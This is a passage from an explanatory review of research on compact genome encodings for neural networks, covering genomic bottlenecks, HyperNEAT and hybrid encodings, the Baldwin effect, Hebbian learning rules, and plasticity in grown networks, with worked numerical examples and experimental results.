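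They then increased gravity by half. The compressed cheetahs did badly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts, while cheetahs that started with the full trained weights improved much more slowly. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest that the sliding gaits don't work in stronger gravity, so the cheetahs with the full weights had to unlearn them first.

The evidence that small genomes generally discourage reward hacking is thin, though such an effect would matter to anyone who designs rewards. It comes from four training runs on one task, with mild compression of a network of only 6,092 parameters. Ordinary training also produced normal running some of the time, so four runs can't show precisely how much compression improves the odds. It is also unclear why compression helped. Shuvaev and colleagues think it prevents the network from fitting quirks of the simulation, but a smaller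 network or another simplifying restriction might have the same effect. In another task, a reward hack might be simpler to encode than the intended behaviour, and compression would then favour the hack.

### What does a 322-fold saving measure?

A compression ratio depends on the size of the original network. In *Complex computation from developmental priors*, Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023) trained a network with no middle neurons on the same digits. Its 7,840 weights ran directly from pixels to answers, and it got 93% right. The 1,973-number genome is about a quarter the size of that network. Most of the 322-fold compression therefore reflects how much larger the original network was than the task required, at least for a score in the low nineties.

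Shuvaev and colleagues used the number of parameters as a stand-in for the information *H*(*G*), but the number of bits needed per parameter can vary. At the usual 32 bits each, the digit genome takes about 63,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes. The ratio would be the same in bits if the parameters of both networks needed the same precision, but they probably don't. A small error in one g-network parameter can alter thousands of weights, whereas rounding a single weight in the large network changes very little. Large networks also have many redundant parameters. Shuvaev and colleagues cite work on pruning that removed 90% of a network's parameters with minimal loss of accuracy. Comparing the fewest bits that each network needs would be fairer and could give a much lower ratio.

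Even at face value, 3,500-fold compression is only about 1/300 of the roughly million-fold gap between the human genome and a full list of the cortex's connections. Larger networks might allow higher ratios, because the labels lengthen slowly as the network grows. But a g-network just big enough to distinguish the neurons might not be able to wire them to do anything difficult.

### Is copying a trained network evolution?

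Shuvaev and colleagues describe their procedure as an inner loop of learning and an outer loop of evolution, but in step 2, whatever the large network has learned goes straight into the genome. This is Lamarckian inheritance, in which animals pass on what they acquire during life. Both loops also use gradients, which give the direction to change each parameter to reduce the error. Natural selection works without gradients, acting only on how well whole animals survive and reproduce.

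Shuvaev and colleagues accept that the Lamarckian step is biologically unrealistic, but argue that its effect resembles that of ordinary evolution. They appeal to the Baldwin effect. If learning a skill quickly helps animals survive, those born closer to having the skill will leave more offspring, and after many generations the skill may be innate, although no animal inherited what its parents had learned. This process could plausibly lead to the same result, but the experiment doesn't simulate it and so can't show whether random mutation would produce such genomes or how long that would take.

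Shuvaev and colleagues also give an argument for why evolution would favour innate ability. In their model, an animal that is right a fraction *c* of the time has a chance α(1 − *c*) of dying at each step. With α = 0.1, an animal that is right 94% of the time has a 0.6% chance of dying at each step, and one that guesses among ten options has a 9% chance. Within several dozen generations of their simulation, animals born competent had completely replaced those that had to learn everything. But the model includes no disadvantage to innate ability, and the researchers admit that it doesn't explain why young mammals are helpless for so long.

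The experiments show that some short wiring rules produce competent networks. This wasn't obvious beforehand, because a small genome can specify relatively few wirings, and all of them might have been useless.

### Training the wiring rules directly

Barabási and colleagues removed the copying step. Their genome describes which genes each neuron expresses and how strongly the products of any two genes attract or repel each other. The weights are

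*W* = *XOX*ᵀ,

where each row of *X* lists one neuron's gene activity, *O* is the table of interactions between genes, and ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Suppose the first neuron expresses gene A at level 1 and gene B at level 0.5, and the second expresses only gene B, at level 1. If A attracts B with strength 2 and B repels B with strength 1, the weight from the first neuron to the second is 1 × 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 1.5.

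After each batch of images, Barabási and colleagues adjusted *X* and *O*, threw away the weights and built new ones from the revised rules. They never copied a fully trained network, but they did calculate gradients through all the weights of the large network.

The first version saved little because it stored every neuron's gene activity separately. To match the 7,840-weight network's score of 93%, it needed nine genes and about 90% as many parameters. In a second version, each gene's activity peaked at one point on a grid of neurons and faded with distance, so three numbers per gene described its activity across the whole grid. This genome doesn't grow when neurons are added to the grid. With a large middle layer, the second version scored above 80% at about 4,000-fold compression, with around 150 parameters.

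An encoding with no biology in it, which produced the weights by mixing fixed random patterns in learned proportions, did about as well as the gene-like rules on the same network. The result therefore seems to depend more on how few adjustable numbers the task requires than on the gene-like rules. However, the gene-like rules did beat the random patterns on the network without a middle layer when both had very few parameters.

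Barabási and colleagues also selected genomes for how well their networks could learn. Each network saw one example of each of five unfamiliar handwritten characters, took two training steps and then had to recognise new examples. Networks from a genome with 10-fold compression averaged 90.5%, slightly better than the 89.5% of an uncompressed network trained for the same purpose, and those with 1,000-fold compression still averaged 83.2%. As the outer training continued, the uncompressed network began to overfit and its score fell, but the compressed ones did not overfit. Shuvaev and colleagues' genomes did not make networks learn faster, but they had been selected only for the starting score.

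### Small genomes found by evolution

Other researchers have found compact genomes without using gradients. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who sorted neurons into types and evolved the probability that a neuron of one type connects to a nearby neuron of another. The resulting networks could innately carry out basic computations and control movement. Their neurons communicated in brief pulses, as real neurons do, which made them more realistic than most model neurons.

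Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026), in *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, evolved genomes for a harder problem. A young animal has to feed and escape while its brain is still growing, so its wiring must work at every age. They used HyperNEAT and gave the formula the animal's age *T* as an extra input:

*w* = CPPN(*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂, *T*).

The simulated animals either turned to follow moving stripes, as young fish do, or swam towards a light. Fehrman and colleagues tried each task with neurons arranged as in a fish and in an abstract ring, and ran evolution five times for each condition.

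Genomes evolved on only the youngest or only the mature brain generally failed at other ages. With the fish-like layout, for example, a controller evolved for the youngest brain mostly didn't respond to the stripes at later ages, while one evolved for the mature brain often spun continuously at younger ages. Genomes selected for their average score at just three ages usually worked at the ages in between too, though less reliably for swimming towards light. These genomes also had an age input, so the comparison doesn't show how much that input and selection at several ages each contributed.

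The experiment answers the main objection to Shuvaev and colleagues, because evolution found these genomes using only scores, with no trained network to copy. But the behaviours are much simpler, and the genome specified only the connections. The researchers themselves set when each neuron appeared, where it was, how quickly it responded and how the senses were arranged at each age.

### Leaving some of the wiring to chance

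A genome that sets only the odds of each connection can produce a different network every time. Lachi, Huang and colleagues adapted Stöckl, Lang and Maass's cell types to gradient-based training in *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*. For each pair of types, their genome gives the average weight and how much individual weights vary around it, and the decoder draws each weight at random from that distribution. Specifying every connection between two layers of 128 neurons individually takes 16,384 weights. With 16 types in each layer, the genome needs only 256 averages and 256 amounts of variation.

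On both digits and CIFAR-10, the g-network did better at low compression and the random wiring at high compression. Lachi and colleagues conclude that chance may be particularly useful to animals with large brains. But the random wiring also uses cell types, while the g-network computes each weight from individual labels, so the advantage at high compression could come from the cell types rather than from chance.

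The randomness clearly reduced performance on movement tasks. Even without compression, the randomly wired networks earned only about 75% of the ordinary network's reward when controlling a four-legged "ant", and about 45% on HalfCheetah. Performance declined slowly as the number of types fell, then dropped sharply at around 16 types.

In a better test of the effect of chance, Lachi and colleagues used a single genome for the ant. They compared networks drawn at random from this genome with a network in which every weight had its average value. The random networks did substantially better on average. The training helps explain this result, because it scored only networks with randomly drawn weights and so never directly rewarded the average network for working well.

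Chance also made individuals with the same genome differ in ability. Among 100 ants, those that walked well on normal legs tended to walk well on longer ones too (a correlation of 0.64). For a simulated four-legged robot, skill on rough ground was almost unrelated to skill on stairs (0.065). Lachi and colleagues interpret this as specialisation, which could help some members of a population survive when conditions change. A trade-off between the two skills would give a negative correlation, but even unrelated skills make it more likely that at least one individual can cope with a new terrain. Its offspring would inherit its genome but not the wiring that chance produced.

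### Repeating a module

Compression should be most effective when a task has a repeating structure. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi et al., 2026) tests this with networks that grow by copying a module. Each network receives a string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. In the parity task, the first module has to report whether the last two digits contain an odd number of 1s, the second does the same for the last three, and so on. The second task is to report whether the latest digit matches the one a given number of steps earlier.

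All the modules have the same internal wiring, but earlier work had shown that the connections between modules couldn't also be copied. Hamidi and colleagues either trained those connections directly or used a g-network to generate them. Direct training needs weights in proportion to *NM*², where *N* is the longest stretch of digits and *M* is the number of neurons in a module. For *N* = 40 and *M* = 80, the 38 links between modules have 6,400 weights each, or 243,200 in total. The g-network needs only about 3,000 parameters. Roughly two-thirds of these are learned labels for the neurons and modules, so this genome grows with the network, but much more slowly.

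With modules of fewer than 60 neurons, the generated connections also withstood random disturbance better than the directly trained ones. Part of this advantage could come from a difference in the scale of the weights. Hamidi and colleagues applied disturbances of the same absolute size to both kinds of network, and a given disturbance affects larger weights less. The generated connections were also more regular, with a correlation from one module to the next of between 0.67 and 0.90, compared with at most 0.14 after direct training.

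These are toy memory tasks, and parity especially suits a small genome because every module adds one more step of the same calculation. The g-network generated only part of the wiring. Ordinary training set the connections inside the modules and those that read out the answers, and it trained the g-network too. Some g-networks took a long time to start improving, depending on their random starting values.

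### Working backwards from a mouse brain

All these networks are artificial, so they can't show whether a real brain's wiring follows equally short rules. For a model called CONGA, researchers trained a neural cellular automaton, the kind of rule that grew the lizard picture, to reproduce maps of where nerve fibres run in the mouse brain. It outperformed a simple linear model, but only when they limited its size. They also compared the automaton's internal states with real gene activity at the same places in the brain.

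Gene activity contains a good deal of information about large-scale wiring. PsyPost's *New computational tool decodes the molecular rules of brain connectivity* describes an algorithm that looked for matching patterns of gene activity at the two ends of nerve fibres. By assuming that regions with similar values on these patterns connect, it scored 0.88, where 1 is perfect, at predicting which regions of the mouse brain are linked. Each region contains a great many neurons, so the prediction does not specify the wiring between individual neurons. The algorithm also did not have to produce a working network that could control a mouse's behaviour.

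## Does a developmental encoding make good agents easier to find?

A small genome may describe a good agent and still be practically impossible to find. Shuvaev and colleagues found their genomes by copying trained networks, but an outer loop of mutation and selection can't take that shortcut.

How easily a search finds a good genome depends on how small mutations change the score, not just on the genome's length. Suppose a single 50-bit genome works and all the others score zero. There are 2⁵⁰ genomes of that length, about 10¹⁵, and a search can do no better than try them one by one. A list of 800 weights is much longer, but if moving any weight closer to its best value raises the score, mutation and selection will soon find a good list.

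Evolvability is the capacity to produce new variants that are worth selecting. It depends partly on locality, the degree to which small changes to the genome make small changes to the phenotype. Without locality, one good genome gives little guidance about where to look for a better one. Many outer loops also mix the genomes of two parents, a step called crossover or recombination. Evolvability then also depends on recombination robustness, which is how well offspring keep the abilities of good parents.

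### One mutation, one leg or four

Indirect encodings, including developmental ones, give the search fewer numbers to set and let it reuse a good part wherever the agent needs one. They also let a single mutation change many parts together.

Suppose a robot has four legs, each 10 cm long, and would walk faster if they were all 12 cm. A direct genome has an entry for each leg:

front left 10, front right 10, back left 10, back right 10.

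In a direct genome, which lists each leg's length separately, a mutation that adds 2 cm to one entry produces a robot with one long leg. The robot limps, and selection probably removes it before further mutations lengthen the other three legs. An indirect genome has one entry, "leg length 10", and an instruction to build four legs, so the same mutation lengthens all four. If each entry independently has a one in a hundred chance of gaining 2 cm, all four legs lengthen together in one birth out of a hundred with the indirect genome, and in one out of a hundred million with the direct genome.

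The advantage reverses when one leg has to differ from the others. If the back left foot had worn down by 2 cm, the direct genome could compensate with one mutation, while the indirect genome would need a new rule just for that leg.

### How regular does the problem have to be?

In *On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity* (2011), Clune, Stanley and colleagues tested this trade-off on three problems whose regularity they could adjust. Their indirect encoding was HyperNEAT, which computes every weight with one small network of mathematical functions (a CPPN). The main direct encoding they compared it with used the same evolutionary method but mutated each weight separately.

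In the simplest problem, a network had to match a given table of 81 weights. Clune and colleagues set some of the target weights to one shared value and chose the rest at random. After 1,000 generations, HyperNEAT beat the direct encoding only when all 81 targets were the same. The two tied when 90% were the same, and the direct encoding did better at every lower percentage. In the 90% case, HyperNEAT found the shared value within a few generations and set every weight to it, but then failed for hundreds of generations to correct the exceptions.

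HyperNEAT failed at the two ends of the scale for different reasons. A table of 81 random weights almost certainly has no short description, so a compact genome can't specify it. The 90% table can be described briefly by the shared value and a list of eight exceptions, but HyperNEAT had no easy way to reach that description because a mutation to the formula tends to change whole regions of the table.

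This problem suits a direct encoding because each weight contributes to the score independently. In the next problem, each of 49 inputs had to control one particular output, with every other connection switched off. A correct connection might not raise the score until the wrong ones were removed. HyperNEAT outperformed the direct encoding at every level of regularity, even when inputs were paired with outputs at random, because the pattern of one connection on and the rest off repeats 49 times. As the grid shrank and the pattern repeated fewer times, the direct encoding caught up with HyperNEAT and then overtook it.

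The last problem was to make a simulated four-legged robot travel as far as possible in six seconds, using a network with 800 connections. Some of the best HyperNEAT genomes encoded this network with only nine nodes and 26 links. To make the problem less regular, Clune and colleagues gave some of the robot's 12 joints a fixed error of up to 2.5 degrees. They ran evolution 50 times at each level of irregularity, and added a second direct encoding that could also evolve new neurons.

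HyperNEAT beat both direct encodings when the robots had no faulty joints or only one, but the direct encodings did better with eight or twelve, although not every difference there was statistically significant. HyperNEAT's robots usually bounded with all four legs together, or moved three together and the fourth in opposition. Most of the directly encoded robots flailed, tripped and eventually fell over. When Clune and colleagues removed the time limit, only HyperNEAT's robots kept going beyond six seconds on average.

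Clune and colleagues also compared more than a million mutated offspring per encoding with their parents. With HyperNEAT, 5.8% of the offspring were over 20 times fitter than their parents, compared with 0.35% and 0.21% for the two direct encodings. HyperNEAT's worst mutations were also more harmful. These fitness ratios exaggerate the changes in walking, because fitness was 2 to the power of the squared distance. A robot that improved from 1 unit of distance to 2.3 would be about 20 times fitter.

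HyperNEAT also used information that the direct encodings couldn't. The designers had put each leg's neurons in a separate row, so the formula could group neurons by leg. The order of the rows also influenced the gait. All seven robots that paired their front legs with each other and their back legs with each other came from layouts where the front legs' rows were adjacent.

### Evolving rules or a table

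Stuy and Weddington found a larger difference on a single task, foraging. They evolved the creatures' networks from either rewriting rules or a full table of connections, with eight runs of each. After 1,000 generations, the best creatures grown from rules collected 3,802 pieces of food on average, compared with 1,388 for those built from tables. Every population with rules passed 2,000 pieces within 33 generations. Four of the eight populations with tables never did, and the fastest of the others took 151 generations.

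Stuy and Weddington then moved the four best populations of each kind to a maze. After 100 generations there, the best creatures with rules averaged 2,455 pieces, while the best with tables averaged 422. The rules seem to have produced ways of moving that worked in more than one place.

Stuy and Weddington used a third set of eight runs to test whether the rules had simply provided a better starting point. They grew random networks from rules, wrote the networks out as tables and evolved the tables. The average was 1,954, but the runs varied so widely that the improvement over ordinary tables could easily be chance. Most of the benefit therefore came from continuing to evolve the rules.

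That benefit may have come partly from the mutation rate. Stuy and Weddington describe mutation as a 0.5% to 2% chance of changing each entry. At 1%, a mutated table of 65,536 cells would have about 650 changes, and a genome of rules would have one or two. A lower rate might have suited the tables better. The third set of runs can't rule this out, because those tables would have had just as many mutations.

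### What growth does to inheritance

The indirect genomes in these experiments were shorter than the direct ones, so the results don't separate the effect of having fewer numbers from the effect of how the decoder uses them. In *The Cost of Becoming*, Saad Saoud (2026) gave every genome 34 numbers, from which each encoding produced a 34-parameter controller for the same simulated walking robot. The direct encoding used the numbers more or less unchanged. A static generative encoding transformed them in a single calculation. The developmental encoding used them to start a group of simulated cells, which influenced their neighbours over many steps before the controller took its final form.

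Saad Saoud ran evolution 30 times with each encoding, using 64 robots for 90 generations and the same starting genomes. The table gives the medians for the main comparison.

| Measure | Direct | Developmental |
|---|---|---|
| Best final fitness | 1.610 | 1.475 |
| Diversity of the final population | 2.034 | 3.079 |
| Mutants scoring above zero | 91% | 65% |
| Locality (correlation between genetic and phenotypic distance) | 0.574 | 0.394 |
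| Fitness of offspring after crossover, minus the parents' average | −0.161 | −0.766 |
| Viable offspring after crossover | 99.7% | 76% |

The static encoding reached a final fitness of 1.270, and the difference between it and growth was not statistically reliable. Growth clearly produced more varied controllers, but more of the variants were useless, and the extra variety didn't lead to better robots. Saad Saoud concludes that "evolvability" combines the ability to produce many different phenotypes with the ability to pass on what already works, and that these two abilities can conflict.

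A simple case shows why crossover can be so damaging. Suppose a genome grows a leg by repeating a segment, with one number for the segment's length and another for how many to make. One parent makes ten segments of 2 cm, and the other makes two segments of 10 cm, so both have 20 cm legs. A child that inherits the length from one parent and the count from the other will have a leg of either 4 cm or 100 cm. With a direct encoding, both parents would have the entry "20 cm", and so would every child.

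Growth helped the robots withstand damage. When Saad Saoud erased three of the simulated cells with at least eight steps of growth left, the finished robot lost almost no fitness (0.00125). The same damage in the last two steps reduced fitness by 1.385. Nobody had selected for repair, but the remaining steps largely cancelled the early damage.

The study covers one growth process and one robot. People expect a developmental encoding to help mainly by leaving fewer numbers to search, but Saad Saoud removed that advantage by giving every genome the same length. The experiment therefore measures the disadvantages of growth without its main expected benefit. Those disadvantages might be acceptable if a genome of 34 numbers replaced thousands of weights.

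### Adding direct corrections

If an indirect encoding is good at patterns and a direct one is good at exceptions, it makes sense to use both. Clune and colleagues' HybrID evolves HyperNEAT genomes for a while, writes out the networks they produce, and then evolves the individual weights. On the walking robot, it improved on HyperNEAT by 5% with no faulty joints, 27% with four and 64% with eight, and it beat both direct encodings at every level of faults. The second stage mostly kept HyperNEAT's pattern and adjusted it, in one case with only one conspicuous new connection. Stuy and Weddington's converted tables gained much less, perhaps because they started from random rules rather than evolved ones.

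The user has to choose when HybrID switches. Helms and Clune (2017), in *Improving HybrID*, made it switch automatically once progress stalled, and also tried evolving both parts at once:

*w* = CPPN(*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂) + correction.

Each connection has its own correction, which starts at zero. This method did best at matching the table of weights but worst on the problem with 49 inputs. With it, the walking robot travelled a median of 1.48 units across all levels of regularity, compared with 1.43 for HyperNEAT and 2.55 for automatic switching. Helms and Clune suggest that evolving the pattern and the corrections at the same time is difficult because they have to suit each other.

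Robots that kept the formula adapted better when the task changed. Helms and Clune added another error to all the joints and continued evolution for 3,000 generations. The robots that still had a formula reached 2.34 units, compared with 1.46 for those that had switched to separate weights. The switched robots could no longer adjust all their legs with one mutation. They also couldn't easily switch back, because no known method reliably finds an indirect genome for a given network.

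These hybrids also give up compactness, since they need a number for every connection. Clune and colleagues suggested that learning during the agent's life could make the corrections instead, which would keep the genome small. Helms and Clune also point out that learning makes targeted changes, while mutation is random.

### Why gradient training became the standard

Almost all neural networks in practical use store a separate number for most of their weights, and engineers set these numbers with gradients. A gradient calculation shows which way to adjust every weight, and it takes only a few times the computing needed to run the network. A mutation is a guess, and testing it gives the search a single score. Having so many numbers to adjust is therefore a serious handicap for mutation but much less of one for gradients.

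Growth can make gradients hard to use. A simulated cell either divides or doesn't, so a slight change to a gene may have no effect or a sudden large one. Some developmental encodings avoid this problem. Mordvintsev and colleagues used gradients to train the rule that grew their lizard, and Barabási and colleagues trained compact wiring rules the same way.

Indirect encodings have also had mixed results on larger tasks. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) cites studies in which HyperNEAT did poorly on some large problems, such as Atari games, and when the best action changed abruptly from one situation to the next. Some of the software was badly suited to modern graphics processors, which do many calculations at once. *Per-Node Activation Function Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates* (2026) describes a recent version of HyperNEAT that replaces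 a step-by-step procedure for placing neurons with a grid the processor can evaluate in parallel.

Advocates of indirect encodings reply that successful networks already reuse weights. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Clune and colleagues take this as evidence that regular wiring is useful, and note that a person had to choose the regularity there, whereas HyperNEAT searches for it. Stuy and Weddington ask whether a compressed encoding could match large networks with fewer parameters, though their experiment compared two kinds of evolution and did not include gradient training.

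Another reply is that networks with the same output can be organised differently inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull or a butterfly. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had evolved one network in each pair by repeatedly choosing pictures they liked, and gradient training had produced the other. Neuron activity in the evolved butterfly network followed simple, symmetrical patterns, while activity in the trained one was irregular and mostly did not reflect the butterfly's symmetry. Adjusting the evolved networks' weights was also a much better way to vary meaningful features of a picture. Kumar and colleagues suspect that similar disorder makes large AI models worse at learning new things and handling unfamiliar material.

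This is weak evidence for indirect encodings, because both networks in each pair compute colours from positions. The networks differed in the search that produced them. Picbreeder's visitors had no fixed target, and Kumar and colleagues expect that evolving towards a single fixed goal would often create the same disorder. They call the pictures a toy domain and don't claim that Picbreeder's method is better than gradient training.

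Two of the same researchers, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, have since helped to show that gradients can produce tidier networks too. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to compress the internal activity of another, and rewarded the other for activity that was easy to compress. The activity in a butterfly network then followed the butterfly's symmetry more closely. They also tested the method on division in a number system that wraps round after 96, where networks often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the method added to a standard technique, a typical run reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth as many steps as with the standard technique alone, not counting the work of training the compressing network. These tests are small, but if the method works in large models, regular internal structure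 will no longer be much of a reason to choose evolution over gradients.

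## Can a genome specify how to learn instead of what to do?

The encodings compared so far mostly describe an agent's wiring. A genome can instead leave much of the wiring open and specify how experience should change it. This could keep the genome short, because the environment would supply some of the detail. It could also help when the best wiring differs between bodies or places. But the outer loop then has to find a good way of learning, and each new agent starts out incompetent.

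### How learning can guide evolution

In the Baldwin effect, learning guides evolution even though animals don't inherit what their parents learned. The idea goes back to 1896 proposals by James Mark Baldwin and Conwy Lloyd Morgan. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) uses a deliberately extreme example to show how large the effect can be.

Their organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) wirings is useful. A wiring with 19 connections right is no better than one with none right. Each connection has its own gene, which can be 1 (present), 0 (absent) or ? (a switch that the organism sets during its life). The organism learns by repeatedly setting all its switches at random, and stops if it finds the useful wiring.

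Without switches, a nearly correct genome has no advantage over a hopeless one. Suppose instead that each organism has switches and time for 1,000 guesses. An organism with ten correct genes and ten switches has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success at each guess, so it has a 62% chance of finding the wiring. With 11 correct genes and nine switches, the chance is 86%. With five correct genes and 15 switches, it is only 3%. Each extra correct gene therefore improves the organism's chance of success. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes this as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. An organism with even one gene wrongly fixed at 1 or 0 still can't find the wiring, however many guesses it makes.

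In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, evolution with learning found the wiring after far fewer than a million organisms, while evolution without learning never found it. Mating was part of the difficulty, because a perfect organism that mates with an ordinary one will probably have children without the perfect combination. Without learning, such organisms would average fewer than one good child, so the combination would die out even if evolution found it many times. With learning, the average was above one.

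The selection pressure to make the whole network innate was weak. An organism with two switches left to learn needs only about four guesses to set them correctly, so fixing those two genetically hardly helps it.

Hinton and Nowlan argued that the effect doesn't require one gene per connection. If each gene influenced many connections, copying acquired skills into the genome would be impractical, because it would be very hard to work out which genetic changes would reproduce the learned wiring. Selection doesn't require that calculation because it depends only on how well organisms do.

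They also acknowledged that the effect matters only where evolution would otherwise struggle. If partly correct wirings gave an organism partial fitness, evolution could improve them step by step without learning. Nobody knows how often real evolution faces problems like theirs. The model also assumes that the organism can recognise the useful wiring when it finds it, an ability that has to evolve first.

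### Robots that start with random weights

Hinton and Nowlan's organisms all learned in the same way, by guessing. In *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, Floreano and Urzelai (2000) used evolution to choose the learning rules. Their genome assigned each connection one of four Hebbian rules but didn't specify its weight. Each robot started life with random weights, and the rules changed them as it moved around.

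The networks were small, with 12 neurons and 144 connections, and the task was simple navigation. Choosing one of four rules for each connection takes two bits, so 288 bits would be enough for the whole network. When Floreano and Urzelai also let the type of encoding evolve, selection favoured the learning rules. *Evolution of Adaptive Synapses* reports that robots with learning rules solved the task faster and better than robots with fixed weights in surroundings that differed significantly from those in which they had evolved.

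### A learning rule for every connection

Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, used the same idea with much larger networks and more flexible rules. At every time step, each weight changes by

Δ*w* = η(*A*·*o*ᵢ·*o*ⱼ + *B*·*o*ᵢ + *C*·*o*ⱼ + *D*),

where *o*ᵢ is the output of the sending neuron and *o*ⱼ is the output of the receiving one. The *A* term depends on their joint activity, so it is the Hebbian part. The *B* and *C* terms each depend on one neuron, and *D* is a constant push up or down. Every connection has its own values of *A*, *B*, *C*, *D* and the learning rate η.

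Suppose a connection has a weight of 0.05, with η = 0.1, *A* = 1, *B* = −0.5, *C* = 0.2 and *D* = 0.1. If the sending neuron's output is 0.6 and the receiving neuron's is 0.5, the terms in the bracket are 0.3, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. They add up to 0.2, so the weight rises by 0.02 to 0.07. If the receiving neuron's output is −0.5 instead, the terms add up to −0.6, and the weight falls by 0.06 to −0.01.

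The genome contains these coefficients but no starting weights. Each agent starts with random weights between −0.1 and 0.1. It never receives a reward during its life, and only the outer loop uses its score. Each generation, the outer loop tests 200 or 500 randomly altered copies of the current genome, depending on the task, and moves the genome towards the copies that scored well. Najarro and Risi used the same procedure to evolve ordinary fixed weights for comparison.

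In the first task, the agent sees an image of a racing track and controls the steering, accelerator and brake. The best evolved rules scored an average of 872 over 100 attempts, each with new random weights, while the best fixed weights scored 711. A standard method of learning from reward scored 865, and the best published method scored 914. The early layers, which process the image, inherited their weights and did not learn during the agent's life.

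The second task was to make a simulated four-legged robot walk as far as possible in 1,000 steps. Najarro and Risi evolved the rules on an undamaged body and on one with a damaged right front leg, then tested them on a body with a damaged left front leg.

| Body | Used during evolution | Distance with Hebbian rules | Distance with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | Yes | 1,051 | 1,604 |
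| Right front leg damaged | Yes | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Left front leg damaged | No | 452 | 68 |

The robots with fixed weights were clearly faster on the two familiar bodies but almost useless on the new body, where the learning robots could still walk. The learning robots' weights took only 30 to 80 steps to settle into a working pattern, and the robots recovered within a few steps after the researchers set a third of the weights to zero. However, the distances walked come from the best robots of a single evolutionary run, and results on the new body varied widely.

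### A genome larger than its network

The walker's network has 12,288 connections, and its genome has five coefficients for each, or 61,440 in total. Listing the weights directly would take a fifth as many numbers. The experiment therefore shows that evolution can find effective learning rules, but not that a compact genome can encode them.

A genome this large could also encode a fixed wiring diagram in its learning rules. If *A*, *B* and *C* are zero, η is 0.1 and *D* is 0.2, the weight rises by 0.02 at every step, whatever the robot senses. After 50 steps it has gained 1, which far outweighs its random starting value. Rules like this would gradually build a preset network, and the robot would learn nothing from its experience. The damaged-leg test suggests that the evolved rules did more than this, because constant weight changes would build the same network in every body.

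Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, shared this concern and repeated the experiments with new software and more varied conditions. They evolved the walker on four bodies and tested it on a fifth, with front legs 50% longer than usual. The Hebbian network travelled 364 units on average, and the network with fixed weights travelled 202. A third network, with fixed weights and a built-in memory, travelled 314. The results varied so much between attempts that the difference between 364 and 314 means little. A robot can apparently adapt to a new body by remembering recent events, without changing any weights.

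The Hebbian network also lost its advantage in car racing. After both networks evolved on several versions of the task, with altered friction or a constant sideways force, the one with fixed weights scored 784 on the ordinary version and the Hebbian network scored 674.

Learning without reward has another limit, which Palm and colleagues point out. An agent that never observes its reward can't respond when the reward changes. For example, suppose red food is nourishing in one season and poisonous in the next. Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2026), in *Big Brains and Changing Environments*, evolved agents for a world like this, using a rule that includes reward:

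Δ*w* = *R*·η·*e*.

*R* is the latest reward minus its recent average, and *e* is a fading record of how active the two neurons have been together. If an agent usually earns about 0.2 and then loses 1 by eating poison, *R* is about −1.2, so if η is positive, the connections that were active just beforehand weaken. The norns in *Creatures* learned in much the same way.

An unchanging world can be a better place to start evolving learners than a changing one. When food colours changed unpredictably, agents whose ancestors had first evolved in an unchanging world did better and had larger networks than agents whose ancestors had always lived with the changes. Heesom-Green and colleagues made larger networks use more energy, so agents could sustain them more easily where food was easier to obtain.

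### Fewer rules than connections

If many connections shared a rule, the genome could be smaller, and the rules might also have to be more general. Palm and colleagues tested this by giving the walker between one and 384 rules for its 12,288 connections. They evolved both the rules and their assignment to connections.

Walkers with shared rules barely moved on the ordinary body, travelling between −1 and 3 units, compared with 928 for walkers with a separate rule for each connection. After the researchers changed the search method, the best result with shared rules was 555. They suspect that evolution can't improve a rule until connections have been assigned to it, and can't assign connections until the rules do something useful.

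The bottleneck also limited only the number of rules. To search for the assignments, the program stored a number for every possible pairing of a connection with a rule, or almost 1.2 million numbers with 96 rules. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a short genome can specify good rules.

Pedersen and Risi avoided the chicken-and-egg problem by starting with a separate rule for every connection. They periodically merged similar rules and continued evolving the smaller set. Palm and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the number of rules and improved performance in unfamiliar environments. Good small sets of rules do exist, so the failure seems to lie in the search method.

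Even then, the genome has to record which rule each connection uses. With 96 rules, that takes about 6.6 bits per connection, so the genome still grows with the network. Najarro and Risi suggested an indirect encoding for the rules. In principle, a formula like HyperNEAT's could calculate each connection's rule from the positions of the two neurons it connects, and the genome would not have to grow with the network.

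### Learning in grown networks

Another way to keep the genome small is to use one rule for the whole network. Medvid and colleagues did this with their 50,000 MorphoNAS networks, which grow from chemical signals. Each weight changed by

Δ*w* = η·*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ − λ*w*,

where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the activities of the two neurons and λ makes weights decay towards zero. Every connection used the same η and λ, so learning added only two numbers to a genome of 54. If η is negative, the rule is anti-Hebbian, and connections weaken when both neurons are active.

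Medvid and colleagues tested every network on the pole-balancing task CartPole with 75 combinations of η and λ. The table shows how much each group gained when every network had its own best setting, how often plasticity did harm, and how much of the gain disappeared when the whole group shared one setting.

| Score without plasticity (out of 500) | Networks improved | Average gain | Harm rate | Gain lost with a shared setting |
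|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 15% | 2.2 | 1.3% | 59% |
| 200 to 350 | 50% | 35.7 | 18.5% | 52% |
| 350 to 450 | 93% | 60.6 | 42.0% | 86% |
| 450 to 475 | 84% | 22.5 | 48.5% | 89% |
| 475 or more | 20% | 7.7 | – | 100% |

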